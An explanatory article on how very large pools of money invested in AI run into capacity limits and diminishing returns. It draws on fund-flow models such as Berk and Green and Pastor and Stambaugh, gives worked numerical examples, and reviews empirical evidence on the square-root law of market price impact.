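# Investing very large sums in AI: capacity limits and shrinking returns

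## What investment capacity means and how large the sums are

Investment capacity is the amount of money that a strategy or an asset can take before the next dollar is expected to earn no more than it would elsewhere. The idea comes from fund management, where managers who do well with a small fund attract more money and then often find the larger sum harder to invest. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI companies now raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, and some of their investors have hundreds of billions to place. An investor with $300 million can buy almost any AI asset on sale, but an investor with $300 billion can buy few of them without moving the price, taking control of the company or waiting years for large enough deals.

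Investors judge a return against a benchmark, the index or passive portfolio they could have held instead. A common benchmark is the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest listed US companies. Alpha is the return above the benchmark after adjusting for risk. If a fund returns 12% in a year when its benchmark returns 10%, and the manager took no more risk than the benchmark, the gross alpha is 2%, before fees. If the manager charges 1.5%, the net alpha is 0.5%.

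The finance researchers Basilico and Johnsen, whose work Alpha Architect (2018) summarises, define a strategy's capacity as the level of assets under management (the total value of what the manager runs) at which no further investment earns alpha above a chosen minimum. A fund may have exceeded its capacity while its average return still looks excellent, because the good investments it made when it was small raise the average.

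Growth helps a fund at first because it spreads fixed costs over more money. Vangelisti (2004), writing about stock funds that trade by quantitative rules, argues that limits on trading and ownership later begin to erode the value the strategy adds. His estimates of capacity vary widely with the trading costs he assumes, so he treats capacity as a range. That is a reason to doubt any single figure for how much money AI can absorb.

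How hard an asset is to buy in bulk depends partly on its daily volume, the value of its trades on an average day. If a company's shares trade $500 million a day and an investor keeps its own buying to a tenth of that, a $1.5 billion position takes 30 trading days to build. The difficulty also depends on market depth, which is how much an investor can trade before the price moves by a given amount. In a shallow market, even slow buying pushes the price up. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, points out that a manager with a very large holding has to start selling early, while trouble is still only a possibility. Some of that trouble never comes, and the fund has then borne the cost of selling for no benefit.

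Free float is the part of a company's shares that the public can trade. Founders, early backers and governments often hold the rest. The float can be small. SpaceX, a rocket company with an AI business, raised $86.2 billion when it listed in 2026 at a value of $1.8 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Bloomberg analysis. It therefore sold a little under 5% of its shares. An investor who wanted a 5% stake at that price would have needed $90 billion, more than the whole offering. More shares usually reach the market later, as early holders become free to sell.

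### Four ways to put money into AI

Listed shares are the largest route for investing in AI and the easiest to enter. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, tracks 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the index's value in October 2026. He gives no dollar total, but a rough one can be estimated from Hoffman (2026), *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, which counted 218 companies worth $42.4 trillion, or 62% of the index, in July. Hoffman's definition includes utilities and industrial suppliers and is too loose to be much use as a measure of AI, but his figures imply an index worth about $68 trillion. At that level, Bianco's 41 companies are worth roughly $33 trillion. Anyone who holds the S&P 500 therefore already has about half of that investment in AI companies, and a manager who picks AI shares and uses the index as a benchmark is trying to outperform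 a portfolio that is also about half AI.

Investors buy stakes in private companies mostly through funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to investors it has picked. S&P Global (2026) counted $179.33 billion in AI rounds of $1 billion or more in the first quarter of 2026, of which OpenAI raised $122 billion. Access to these rounds often depends on what an investor brings besides money, such as customers, information or global reach, according to *Looking beyond mega-caps*, an outlook from the asset manager Wellington (Craig and Watson, 2026).

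An investor can also own data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI models, and the power equipment that supplies them. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. According to Bloomberg figures cited by 凤凰网, six of them will spend more than $850 billion on AI-related projects in 2026. Outside investors finance or own sites that the hyperscalers lease.

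The remaining way to invest is to lend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the Federal Reserve's November estimate that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing is outstanding. "Public" here means debt that companies sell on open markets, not government borrowing. The Fed adds that private credit, lending by funds and insurers outside those markets, makes the total harder to measure. Loans can take a great deal of money, but a lender gets only interest and repayment, with no share of any further gains, so lending isn't what most people mean by a bet on AI.

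Adding these four figures together would be a mistake. The share and debt figures are totals at one point in time, while the private-company figure covers three months of fundraising and the data-centre figure covers a year of spending. The figures also overlap. When a hyperscaler sells a bond to pay for a data centre, the same dollars count towards both the debt and data-centre figures, and the finished building helps support the value of the company's shares.

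### Who holds the large pools

Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of governments, often out of oil and gas income. They manage more than $15 trillion, according to a study by Spain's IE University described in *地缘政治变局推动主权基金变身“国家战略引擎”！加速布局AI与半导体* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Their assets and those of public pension funds may together reach $58.7 trillion by the end of the decade, according to a forecast in Chief Investment Officer's *Sovereign Fund, Public Pension Assets to Rise to $58.7T*. Only part of that is available for AI, because these funds also hold government bonds, property and shares in other industries. But the pension funds already invest heavily in technology companies, which made up about 44% of their share holdings, or $610 billion, in a Bloomberg review of more than 70 funds reported by 凤凰网. Simply holding a stock market index would account for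 much of that.

Technology companies invest their own cash, and until recently the largest had more than they could use. But in the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). Companies that spend more than they bring in need outside money, and they mostly borrow it, which is one reason the market for AI loans has grown so fast.

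SoftBank, a listed Japanese holding company led by its founder, Masayoshi Son, is harder to classify. It buys very large stakes in technology companies, partly with borrowed money. It has repeatedly put a large part of its wealth into a few holdings, whereas a pension fund spreads its risk across thousands.

Venture capital firms raise money from pension funds, endowments and other institutions and buy stakes in young private companies. Craig and Watson report that the five managers that raised the most in the first quarter of 2026 took 73.1% of all the money investors committed to venture funds. The same firms recur in the largest deals. According to S&P Global, Andreessen Horowitz joined 12 AI rounds of $1 billion or more between January 2025 and March 2026, Sequoia joined eight and Lightspeed joined seven. An institution that spreads its money over several of these firms may own the same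 few companies through each of them.

Hedge funds pool money from institutions and wealthy individuals, and their managers can borrow money and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. A few specialise in AI, and the best known is Situational Awareness, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. These funds are much smaller than sovereign funds, but they trade mainly in listed shares and options and can change their holdings much faster.

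### How the size of a pool shrinks the list of companies

An investor with $300 billion to invest who will own at most 5% of any company must buy shares in companies worth at least $6 trillion in total ($300 billion divided by 0.05). The total is that low only if the investor takes the full 5% of every company. An investor might set such a limit because the United States requires disclosure of holdings above 5% of a listed company's voting shares, and because a bigger stake is harder to sell and draws its owner into how the company is run.

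Suppose also that a position must be at least 0.5% of the pool to matter. (If a holding of that size doubles, the whole pool gains half a percent, and anything smaller hardly repays the work of choosing it.) For this investor the smallest useful position is $1.5 billion. Since $1.5 billion can be no more than 5% of the company, every company worth less than $30 billion drops out. The same rules leave an investor with $300 million almost unconstrained:

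| | Pool of $300 billion | Pool of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of companies needed, at 5% of each | $6 trillion | $6 billion |
| Smallest position that matters, at 0.5% of the pool | $1.5 billion | $1.5 million |
| Smallest company that can supply it | $30 billion | $30 million |

In general, if the pool is *W*, the ownership limit *c* and the smallest useful position a fraction *m* of the pool, the investor needs companies worth *W*/*c* in total and must ignore any company worth less than *mW*/*c*. Both thresholds rise in proportion to the pool. A higher ownership limit lowers them, but even at 10% the smallest eligible company is worth $15 billion. For an investor who prefers to hold 1% of each company, the minimum is $150 billion.

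The $6 trillion is not much of an obstacle in listed shares. Five percent of the companies on Bianco's list would come to about $1.7 trillion, and 5% of the chipmaker Nvidia, worth more than $5 trillion, would alone absorb $250 billion. But a large investor has fewer companies to choose from. It can buy the largest ones, but they already make up a big part of the benchmark, so a portfolio of them will tend to return about what the benchmark does. By the definition of capacity, money that does no better than the alternative has exceeded it, even if the investor had no difficulty investing it.

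Outside the stock market, the limit is more often time. The IE University study found that sovereign funds made $404 billion of direct investments across 391 deals in the 18 months to December 2025. About a third of that, or some $135 billion, went to AI. This is less than half of the $300 billion that the investor in the example has to place, although the study covers only publicly disclosed deals. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was the most active sovereign investor in the first half of 2026 and placed $15.2 billion across all sectors, according to Zawya's *UAE's Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026* (2026). At that pace, investing $300 billion would take about ten years. Data centres ease the ownership problem because one investor can own a whole site, but building the site takes time.

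Funds run into capacity limits far below $300 billion. Craig and Watson give the example of a $5 billion fund that aims to return three times its money before fees, and so needs about $15 billion of proceeds. A $50 million investment that returns five times its cost brings in $250 million, only 1.7% of what the fund needs. The manager would have to find and look after about 60 such successes, which helps explain why a fund of that size prefers a few very large funding rounds. Morningstar's *Why Fund Capacity Is About More Than Assets Under Management* lists the signs of this pressure in ordinary stock funds: a drift toward larger companies, more holdings, less frequent trading and more idle cash. None of these proves that a fund is too big, because a manager might do any of them for other reasons.

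### Three separate questions

The arithmetic above gives a reason to expect an investor's percentage return to fall as that investor's own pool grows, and many professionals expect the same. In his 2016 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders, quoted by the asset manager Diamond Hill, Warren Buffett wrote that "huge sums invariably act as an anchor on investment performance". He added that most managers still seek new money because their fees rise with the amount they manage. Buffett's view deserves weight because he has run one of the largest pools in the world, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement.

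Returns could fall for all investors as more money enters AI. Even an investor with $300 million who never moves a price could earn less because others have bid up what it wants to buy or built more data centres than customers will pay for. The largest funds could also do badly for reasons of their own without returns falling for everyone. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that spending on data centres, power and chips will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, more relative to the US economy than past booms in railroads, highways or telecommunications. Whether returns fall depends on how fast demand for AI grows alongside this spending.

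Profit in dollars can rise even as the percentage return falls. Fund researchers measure this profit by value added, which is gross alpha multiplied by the sum invested. A manager who earns 5% alpha on $1 billion adds $50 million a year. If the fund grows to $4 billion and alpha drops to 2%, value added rises to $80 million. If the fund then grows to $10 billion and alpha drops to 0.5%, value added falls back to $50 million, so the fund passed its capacity before it reached $10 billion.

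## Theory: why each added dollar tends to earn less

The fall in alpha in the last example was an assumption. Perold and Salomon (1991), in *The Right Amount of Assets Under Management*, gave an early explanation for it, based mostly on trading costs. If a fund doubles and its manager keeps the same list of investments, the manager must buy twice as much of each. Larger orders cost more per dollar invested, because the buyer uses up the shares on offer at the current price and has to pay more for the rest. As the fund grows, the percentage return falls, but the gain in dollars rises for a while because the return is earned on more money.

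The total dollar gain stops rising once an extra trade would cost more than it is expected to earn. Suppose a manager expects another $100 million of a share to beat the benchmark by $2 million, but buying it would push up the price and cost $3 million. A sensible manager doesn't place the order. Money that arrives after this point adds nothing to the total gain. The total stays the same if the manager keeps the new money out of the strategy, but the percentage return keeps falling because the same gain is spread over a larger fund.

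A manager who charges a fixed percentage of assets still profits from taking money beyond the fund's best size, at the expense of existing clients. Perold and Salomon argue that performance fees reduce this conflict of interest, because the firm then loses revenue if it takes in and trades too much money. They also suggest giving clients a share of the firm or its fees. A sovereign fund that invests only its own government's money has no outside clients whose returns it could dilute, so it has less reason to grow past the best size.

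### Berk and Green's model

By the early 2000s researchers had found that US mutual funds did not beat index funds on average and that funds with good records rarely kept them up. Yet investors kept moving money into funds that had recently done well. Many researchers concluded that the managers had no skill and that their clients were irrational. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that skilled managers and rational clients would produce the same pattern if returns fall as a fund grows.

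In their model managers differ in ability, which is the return above the benchmark that a manager can expect on the first dollar, before costs and fees. Nobody knows a manager's ability for certain, including the manager, so everyone estimates it from past returns. Call the current estimate *a*. Actively managing an amount *q* costs *C*(*q*) a year. Berk and Green assume that each added dollar costs more to manage than the one before, because the manager's research gets spread too thin and larger trades move prices more. If the fee is a fraction *f* of the fund, then

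expected net alpha = *a* − *C*(*q*)/*q* − *f*

When expected net alpha is positive, investors expect to beat the benchmark, so they add money. The fund grows, the cost per dollar rises and expected net alpha shrinks. When it is negative, they take money out. Investors stop moving money when expected net alpha is zero, which means that *a* = *C*(*q*)/*q* + *f*. A better manager ends up with a larger fund, but the clients of both good and mediocre managers can expect about the same return as an index fund's.

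This explains why good performance doesn't last. After a good year, investors raise their estimate of the manager's ability and send more money, until the fund is so large that they again expect no net alpha. Young funds attract more money than older ones for the same good result, because one year is a larger share of their record.

Berk and Green compare this with the way investors finance companies. When people discover that a company has excellent prospects, its share price rises until new buyers expect only a normal return. An ordinary mutual fund sells new units at the value of its holdings, so demand can't push the price above that value, and the fund's size adjusts instead. Both mechanisms apply to AI. Demand for a popular AI company's shares raises their price, while demand for a successful AI hedge fund increases its size. Good companies and good managers are scarce, so in both cases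 most of the gain goes to the company's existing owners or the fund's manager, and little goes to new investors.

Berk and Green set the fee at 1.5% and found that matching the growth and survival of US mutual funds required managers to have an average ability of 6.5% a year on the first dollar. On those figures, about 80% of managers could earn more than their fee if they ran little enough money. Berk and Green chose the ability figures partly by eye, so the exercise shows that the model can fit the data but is a poor measure of how much skill managers have.

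Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles funds whose own investment returns move them away from their best size. A fund that gains 30% in a year, for example, is 30% larger before clients add or withdraw any money. Farnsworth proposes a different account of how fees and flows arise. The criticism affects the exact relation between performance and flows, but it gives no reason to think that large trades are cheap.

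### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical strategy earns a gross alpha of 10% a year on the first dollar, and its average alpha falls by one percentage point for every $10 billion invested. If *q* is the amount invested in billions of dollars, average alpha is 10% − 0.1% × *q*, and value added is *q* times average alpha.

| Invested in the strategy | Average alpha | Alpha on the last dollar | Value added per year | Average alpha if the manager indexes everything above $50 billion |
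|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 9% | 8% | $0.9 billion | 9% |
| $50 billion | 5% | 0% | $2.5 billion | 5% |
| $75 billion | 2.5% | −5% | $1.9 billion | 3.3% |
| $100 billion | 0% | −10% | nil | 2.5% |
| $200 billion | −10% | −30% | −$20 billion | 1.25% |

Value added peaks at $50 billion, although average alpha is still 5% at that size. If the fund grows to $60 billion, average alpha drops to 4%. The new $10 billion adds $400 million, but the original $50 billion earns one percentage point less, a loss of $500 million, so total value added falls by $100 million. The alpha on the last dollar includes the loss on the rest of the fund, so it falls twice as fast as the average.

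An investor who owns all the money should therefore stop at $50 billion, which is the strategy's capacity. Clients of a fund behave differently because each earns the average alpha. At $50 billion, a new client still earns a 5% alpha, while the other clients bear almost all of the loss that the new money causes. If the fund charged no fee and the manager invested everything in the strategy, clients would keep joining until the fund reached $100 billion, where alpha falls to zero.

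A manager with $200 billion can avoid this by putting $50 billion into the strategy and holding the other $150 billion in the benchmark. The fund still makes $2.5 billion, which is 1.25% of $200 billion. Berk and Green expect managers to do this. If the fee is also 1.25%, the manager collects the entire $2.5 billion and clients earn a net alpha of zero. A manager who charges 1% collects the same amount from a $250 billion fund.

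Of the two investors from the opening example, the one with $300 million earns an alpha of 9.97%, or about $30 million a year. The one with $300 billion, after indexing the surplus, earns 0.83%, or $2.5 billion a year, which is about 84 times the gain on a thousand times the money.

Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet, in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, use the same straight line to study real funds. If the first dollar earns *a* and alpha falls by *b* for each further dollar, value added is largest at a size of *a*/2*b*, where it equals *a*²/4*b*. A strategy can therefore be worth more because its first dollar earns more or because its returns fall more slowly. For example, a strategy that earns only 6% on the first dollar but loses just 0.2 percentage points per $10 billion adds the most value at $150 billion, where it earns $4.5 billion a year. The investor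 with $300 million would earn more from the 10% strategy, but the larger investor would earn more from the 6% one. The larger investor could also run both and earn $7 billion a year, provided they don't compete for the same assets. Barras and colleagues found that strategies with higher first-dollar returns tend to be harder to scale up, so a very large investor in AI may be right to pass over the opportunities that earn the most on the first dollar.

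### When the size of the whole industry matters

In Berk and Green's model a fund's return depends on its own size. Pastor and Stambaugh (2010), in *On the Size of the Active Management Industry*, assume instead that it depends on how much money all active managers have between them. As more money chases the same mispriced shares, their prices move closer to fair value and everyone finds fewer bargains. Their equation is

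alpha = *a* − *b* × *s*

where *s* is the share of all invested money, active and passive, that active managers run. Here *a* is the alpha that the first small amount of active money would earn, and *b* measures how quickly crowding removes it.

Pastor and Stambaugh estimated the two numbers from 44 years of US mutual fund data. Under one set of starting assumptions, they estimated *a* at about 6% and *b* at about 7%. With those values, alpha reaches zero when active managers run about 86% (six-sevenths) of the money. The actual share at the start of 2006 was 87%.

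If a single investor controlled all the active money and was indifferent to risk, it would stop at half that share and keep an alpha of 3%. Competing investors together invest twice as much, because each one ignores the effect of its own money on the others' returns. If they dislike risk, they invest slightly less than that, because they want some alpha in return for risks they can't diversify away by holding many funds.

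A manager can also earn alpha only if other investors underperform, because before costs the gains and losses of all investors relative to the whole market add up to zero. Pastor and Stambaugh suggest that many of those who underperform are individuals who pick their own shares. Individuals' direct holdings fell from 48% of US shares in 1980 to 22% in 2007. A very large investor in AI shares may eventually find too few investors to gain from, even if its trades cost nothing.

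Either version could apply, depending on how much funds' strategies overlap. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2014), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, point out that if all funds followed the same strategy, their combined size would matter more than the size of any one fund. If their strategies had nothing in common, each fund's own size would matter more. Large AI investors seem closer to the first case, since the same venture firms repeatedly invest in the same funding rounds. A firm can postpone the limits on a single fund by hiring more managers with their own ideas, but that doesn't reduce crowding across funds.

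### How new money lowers returns in private markets

Returns can also fall when no investor makes a mistake or pays too much to trade. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2026), in *Democratizing Private Markets*, model what happens when ordinary savers gain access to private companies. In the model, the new money substantially changes who owns these companies and lowers their cost of capital (the return they must offer to attract investors), so the companies grow. Private equity starts out with a positive alpha, meaning it returns more than the capital asset pricing model predicts from how strongly it moves with the whole market. That alpha shrinks once the savers arrive. The savers gain very little, even if they face no extra fees, because the private market is too small for the added diversification to matter much to them.

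A lower cost of capital reduces later returns. Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $10 million a year forever and require a return of 10%. The company is worth $100 million. If new investors accept 8%, its value rises to $125 million. The old owners make a one-off gain of 25%, and later buyers earn 8%. The company can also now justify a project that returns 9%, which it would previously have turned down, and taking it on lowers the average return on its investments.

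The one-off gain can easily be mistaken for evidence that more money raises returns. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (Gocmen, Martinez-Toledano and Mittal, 2026) found that the share of US early-stage financing from wealthy individuals tripled between 2004 and 2022. New investors raised the returns of those already there and encouraged them to invest more. This loop can continue for years, but part of an early investor's gain may be the higher price a later investor paid, and that part stops when new money stops arriving. Rising valuations in AI funding rounds are hard to interpret for the same reason.

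### What falling alpha does not imply

An investor whose alpha is zero still earns the benchmark return. If AI shares as a group return 12% in a year, the $200 billion fund in the worked example earns 13.25% before fees, or $26.5 billion. Only $2.5 billion of that comes from skill. An investor who wants exposure to AI and doesn't care about beating the sector may be satisfied with the benchmark return, and Berk and Green's model doesn't rule this out.

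The model assumes that managers can buy the benchmark without changing its return. That is reasonable for $300 billion in large listed companies, since that sum is less than 1% of what the AI companies in the S&P 500 are worth. It is a bad assumption for private companies, where no index fund exists to absorb the surplus. The owner of a pool meant for private AI companies must leave the surplus in cash, put it in listed shares or accept worse deals. The model also takes the benchmark's return as given, so it can't predict whether the AI sector as a whole will do well.

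*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2014) gives a real example of dollar profit rising while alpha fell. In his first five years managing Fidelity's Magellan fund, Peter Lynch earned a gross alpha of 2% a month on average assets of about $40 million, or less than $1 million a month. In his last five years, his alpha was 0.2% a month, but the fund's assets grew to more than $10 billion and the value added rose to over $20 million a month. Someone who looked only at the percentages might have concluded that his early success was luck.

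The paper compares alpha to a project's internal rate of return (the yearly discount rate at which the money paid in and the money paid out have equal value today) and value added to its net present value (what its future cash flows are worth today, less its cost). For an investor deciding where to put $300 billion, value added in dollars is the better guide, though percentage alpha still matters to a client who pays fees on every dollar.

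### The case for increasing returns

Larger investors also have advantages, the most obvious being a lower cost per dollar invested. Suppose the analysts and lawyers needed to invest in AI cost $50 million a year. That is 5% of a $1 billion fund but only 0.05% of a $100 billion fund. If the strategy in the worked example had this fixed cost, the percentage return would rise with size up to about $7 billion and then fall. The size that earns the most dollars would still be $50 billion, because the fixed cost is the same at every size.

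Collins and Mack (1997), in *The Optimal Amount of Assets under Management in the Mutual Fund Industry*, estimated that a company running several kinds of fund was most efficient when managing $20 billion to $40 billion. The estimate is old and concerns the cost of running the company rather than the returns on its investments. It suggests that cost savings matter at sizes well below those of the largest AI pools.

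Wealth can also buy better access and advice. In *Democratizing Private Markets?*, Balloch, Mainardi and colleagues (2026) found that the private equity investments of the most affluent US households outperformed those of the least affluent by 9 percentage points, measured against what the same money would have earned in listed shares. Differences between advisers explained three-quarters of the gap. But individuals' private equity investments performed about as well on average as those of institutions, most of which are far larger. If size kept improving access, the institutions should have been well ahead.

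Bargaining power offers a better argument at very large scale, and it follows from the theory of crowding. In the worked example, a single investor with the strategy to itself would stop at $50 billion and earn 5%. Four equal investors sharing the same opportunities, each maximizing its own profit, would put in $80 billion in total and earn 2%. As the number of investors grows, the total approaches $100 billion and the alpha approaches zero. A large investor therefore gains if it can keep rivals out. An AI company that wants $1 billion can invite dozens of investors to compete, but one that needs $30 billion within a few months has far fewer investors to choose from and may have to offer better terms.

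The remaining advantage is control. Suppose an owner could raise a company's value by $1 billion by replacing its managers or merging it with a rival, at a cost of $100 million. A shareholder with 5% would gain only $50 million, so it has no reason to pay for the change, while one with 60% would gain $600 million. Clayton and de Fontenay, in *Private Equity for All*, note that private equity has long had a reputation for making companies more profitable and beating the market. They argue that opening it to ordinary savers would erode its advantages. An investor also usually pays more per share for a controlling stake and has limited time for each company it runs.

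For any of these advantages to outweigh the costs of size, it has to grow faster than they do. In the worked example, better terms would have to add more than a percentage point to alpha for every extra $10 billion. Most advantages level off long before adding that much. An investor who already sees every important deal gains no further access by doubling in size, and a cost of 0.05% can't fall by more than 0.05%.

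Returns are most likely to rise with size where an investment has a high minimum, few rivals can meet it and the seller can't easily combine smaller investments. A large data centre or an urgent funding round might qualify. The percentage return could jump when an investor becomes big enough to take part, and start falling again as the investor runs out of such deals.

### Predictions that data could refute

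In Berk and Green's model, the best managers run the largest funds and expected net alpha is zero at every size, so finding that large funds do as well as small ones would not refute it. The model can be tested by looking at what happens when a fund's size changes but its manager's skill stays the same. If funds that received a great deal of money for reasons unrelated to skill kept earning the same gross alpha, that would cast doubt on the claim that returns fall with a fund's own size.

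Berk and Green also predict that investors can't use a fund's past returns to predict a positive net alpha while the fund is open to new money. They acknowledge some disputed evidence that performance persists over short periods and in thinly traded assets. That exception could matter for private AI companies, where investors can't add money whenever they like. Berk and Green also predict an average net alpha of zero, but whether the evidence supports this depends on the benchmark. Pastor and Stambaugh found that US active funds trailed the market by 0.88% a year between 1962 and 2006, while Berk and van Binsbergen found no significant shortfall when they compared funds with the index funds that investors could have bought.

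Another test of the model is how investors respond to good returns. If a fund's returns fall steeply as it grows, a small inflow can remove its alpha, so a good year should attract less money than it would at other funds. Van Binsbergen, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Capital Allocation and the Market for Mutual Funds*, found this pattern among US stock funds. This is better evidence for the model than a zero average alpha, because investors who merely chase good returns would be unlikely to hold back from those funds in particular. Spais and Kourogenis (2025) test the effect of size more directly by comparing the value added by 2,331 US funds with a simulation in which size has no effect.

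If crowding across the industry lowers returns, the alpha of small funds should fall as the industry grows, even when their own size hasn't changed. A fall only among the largest funds would point to limits on each fund instead. The 2026 model of private markets can also be tested on companies, because it predicts that their cost of capital will fall when savers' money pours in.

The crowding theory is slow to test because investors move only a little money in response to poor returns. The active share therefore hardly changes, and researchers can't see what alpha would be at a very different share. Pastor and Stambaugh added 20 simulated years of data to the 44 they had, and in the typical run the uncertainty about *b* fell only from 3.1 percentage points to 2.8.

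## Trading data: how far large orders move prices

Berk and Green assumed that each added dollar costs more to invest than the one before. For listed shares, researchers can use exchange records to measure part of that cost, called price impact, which is the change in price that an investor's own buying or selling causes. Price impact follows a fairly regular pattern, so investors can estimate how large a position in an AI company can become before the cost of buying it uses up the expected gain.

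### How a large order reaches the market

A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. An investor who wants shares at once sends a market order, which takes the cheapest offers first. Very little is available at the best price at any moment. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) put the amount at about 0.01% of a day's trading for the most liquid shares in Tokyo. For a company with $2 billion of shares traded a day, that would be $200,000.

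A fund that wants $20 million of those shares therefore divides the purchase into small "child orders" and sends them over minutes, hours or days. Traders call the whole purchase a metaorder. In the Tokyo records, most metaorders were between 0.1% and 1% of a day's volume and had about 10 child orders. Metaorders of 10% were rare and typically took about 90 minutes.

The price still rises when the fund splits its order, because new sellers tend to ask for a little more than the sellers it has already bought from. Other traders may also suspect that the buyer has information they lack.

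### From a straight line to a square root

The economist Albert Kyle published the classic model of this process in 1985. One trader in the model knows what a share is really worth, while others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A dealer sees the total of all orders but can't tell who sent them. Heavy buying makes it more likely that the informed trader is among the buyers, so the dealer raises the price in proportion:

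price change = *λ* × *Q*

Here *Q* is the net amount bought. The slope *λ* increases with how much the informed trader knows and decreases with the amount of uninformed trading, which helps hide the informed trader's orders. The price change is permanent because it reflects real information about the company. A straight line also seems natural because, as *The two square root laws of market impact* (2023) points out, two successive orders of half the size should together move the price as far as one full order.

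Records of real orders show a curve instead. On average,

impact = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

where *σ* is the share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily price changes), *V* is its daily volume and *Y* is a constant somewhat below or near one. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. The first half of an order causes about 71% of the total move.

In the formula, price impact depends on the order's size relative to trading volume, not on the company's value. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, notes that a company is typically worth about 200 times its daily volume, so an order that is tiny relative to the company can still move the price noticeably. If *Y* is one, buying 1% of a day's volume, or 0.005% of the company, moves the price by a tenth of its daily volatility. If impact were proportional to order size, the move would be ten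 times smaller.

### Evidence from Tokyo and from Apple

The square root fits well only over a certain range of order sizes. *Crossover from linear to square-Root market impact* (2018) used about 8 million institutional orders and found that it fits orders between roughly 0.1% and 10% of the volume traded, while the impact of smaller orders is closer to a straight line. The evidence above 10% is confusing. *Co-impact* (2018) found that impact seems to level off or even fall in that range, and *Beyond the square root* (2014), using several million US orders, found evidence for a logarithmic curve, which also flattens at large sizes.

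A very large investor shouldn't rely much on the extra flattening, because the review *Order flow and price formation* (2021) suggests it may be a selection effect. Traders are more likely to complete a huge order when plenty of shares are on offer. If the price rises too far and they stop halfway, the records show a smaller order.

Much of the early data also came from particular firms and could reflect their habits. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, avoided this by covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from the same account as one metaorder, and kept only stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. Because the exchange reassigned account numbers in 2015, they counted stocks separately before and after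 the change, for a total of 2,299 cases.

For each case they fitted impact, in units of daily volatility, to *c* × (*Q*/*V*)^*δ*, estimating the exponent *δ* from the data. In Kyle's model the exponent is 1. The average estimate was 0.489, with a standard deviation across shares of only 0.071. They then simulated markets in which the exponent was exactly 0.5 and again got 0.489, with almost the same spread. After correcting for that bias, they put the true figure at 0.500. The constant *c*, which corresponds to *Y*, averaged 0.84. They got much the same exponent for 1,293 active traders analysed one at a time. This study is the strongest evidence for the law because no fund chose which orders to include, although it covers only one exchange and orders that finished within a trading session.

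Maitrier and colleagues used records from the same exchange for 100 liquid securities to test whether prices move because of what traders know. They kept the real sequence of market orders but randomly reassigned the traders' identities, then grouped the orders into artificial metaorders that nobody had planned. These followed the same square-root curve as the real ones. For a given size, how long an order took also made little difference to how far the price moved. The result counts against theories in which prices move because other traders recognise an informed buyer. It isn't conclusive, because the artificial metaorders consist of real trades made while real metaorders were under way, and the real metaorders may have caused some of the price movement.

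*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) covers trading in Apple shares over 178 days between December 2024 and August 2025. Vasaikar, an independent researcher, used Nasdaq data that don't identify traders, so he had to infer which trades belonged to the same large order. He divided each day into 30-second intervals, marked each as mostly buying or mostly selling, and treated an unbroken run of intervals in one direction as a single order. He found 1,012 such orders in the first 20 days.

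Vasaikar fixed the exponent at one half and estimated *Y* at 0.69. A run of buying usually includes several investors' trades, which roughly doubles the estimate, so he also gives a corrected value of 0.34. When he let the exponent vary, he got 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66. That rules out a straight line but allows quite different curves. He fitted the curve to averages for four size groups, which by his estimates correspond to orders of roughly 0.1% to 0.7% of a day's volume. The study is a useful sign that Apple behaves like other shares, but it provides little evidence about orders worth billions.

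### Disagreement over the cause

Researchers agree far more on the square-root law than on its cause. In *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, Maitrier and Bouchaud (2026) accept the law as a fact that still lacks a convincing explanation.

One explanation assumes that some investors would sell at higher prices but haven't yet posted offers, and that the amount they would sell grows in proportion to the distance above the current price. To find sellers for an order of size *Q*, the price must rise by an amount *x* such that ½*Γx*² = *Q*, where *Γ* measures how fast the willing supply grows. The rise is then proportional to √*Q*, whether or not the buyer has any information about the asset's value. Bouchaud favours this account. He reports that his employer, the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, placed purely random trades as an experiment in 2010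 and 2011 and found that they had the same short-term impact as its ordinary trades. But the usual version of the theory requires patient traders' share of the volume to be only about one three-hundredth, and Maitrier and colleagues found that it was about half in Tokyo.

Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the law from the fact that past returns barely predict short-term returns. If an uninformed investor's trading moved the price in a predictable pattern, others would trade on the pattern until it disappeared. The investor's impact must then behave like a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bonart expects impact to grow closer to a straight line for investors whose short-term information is strong relative to their effect on the price.

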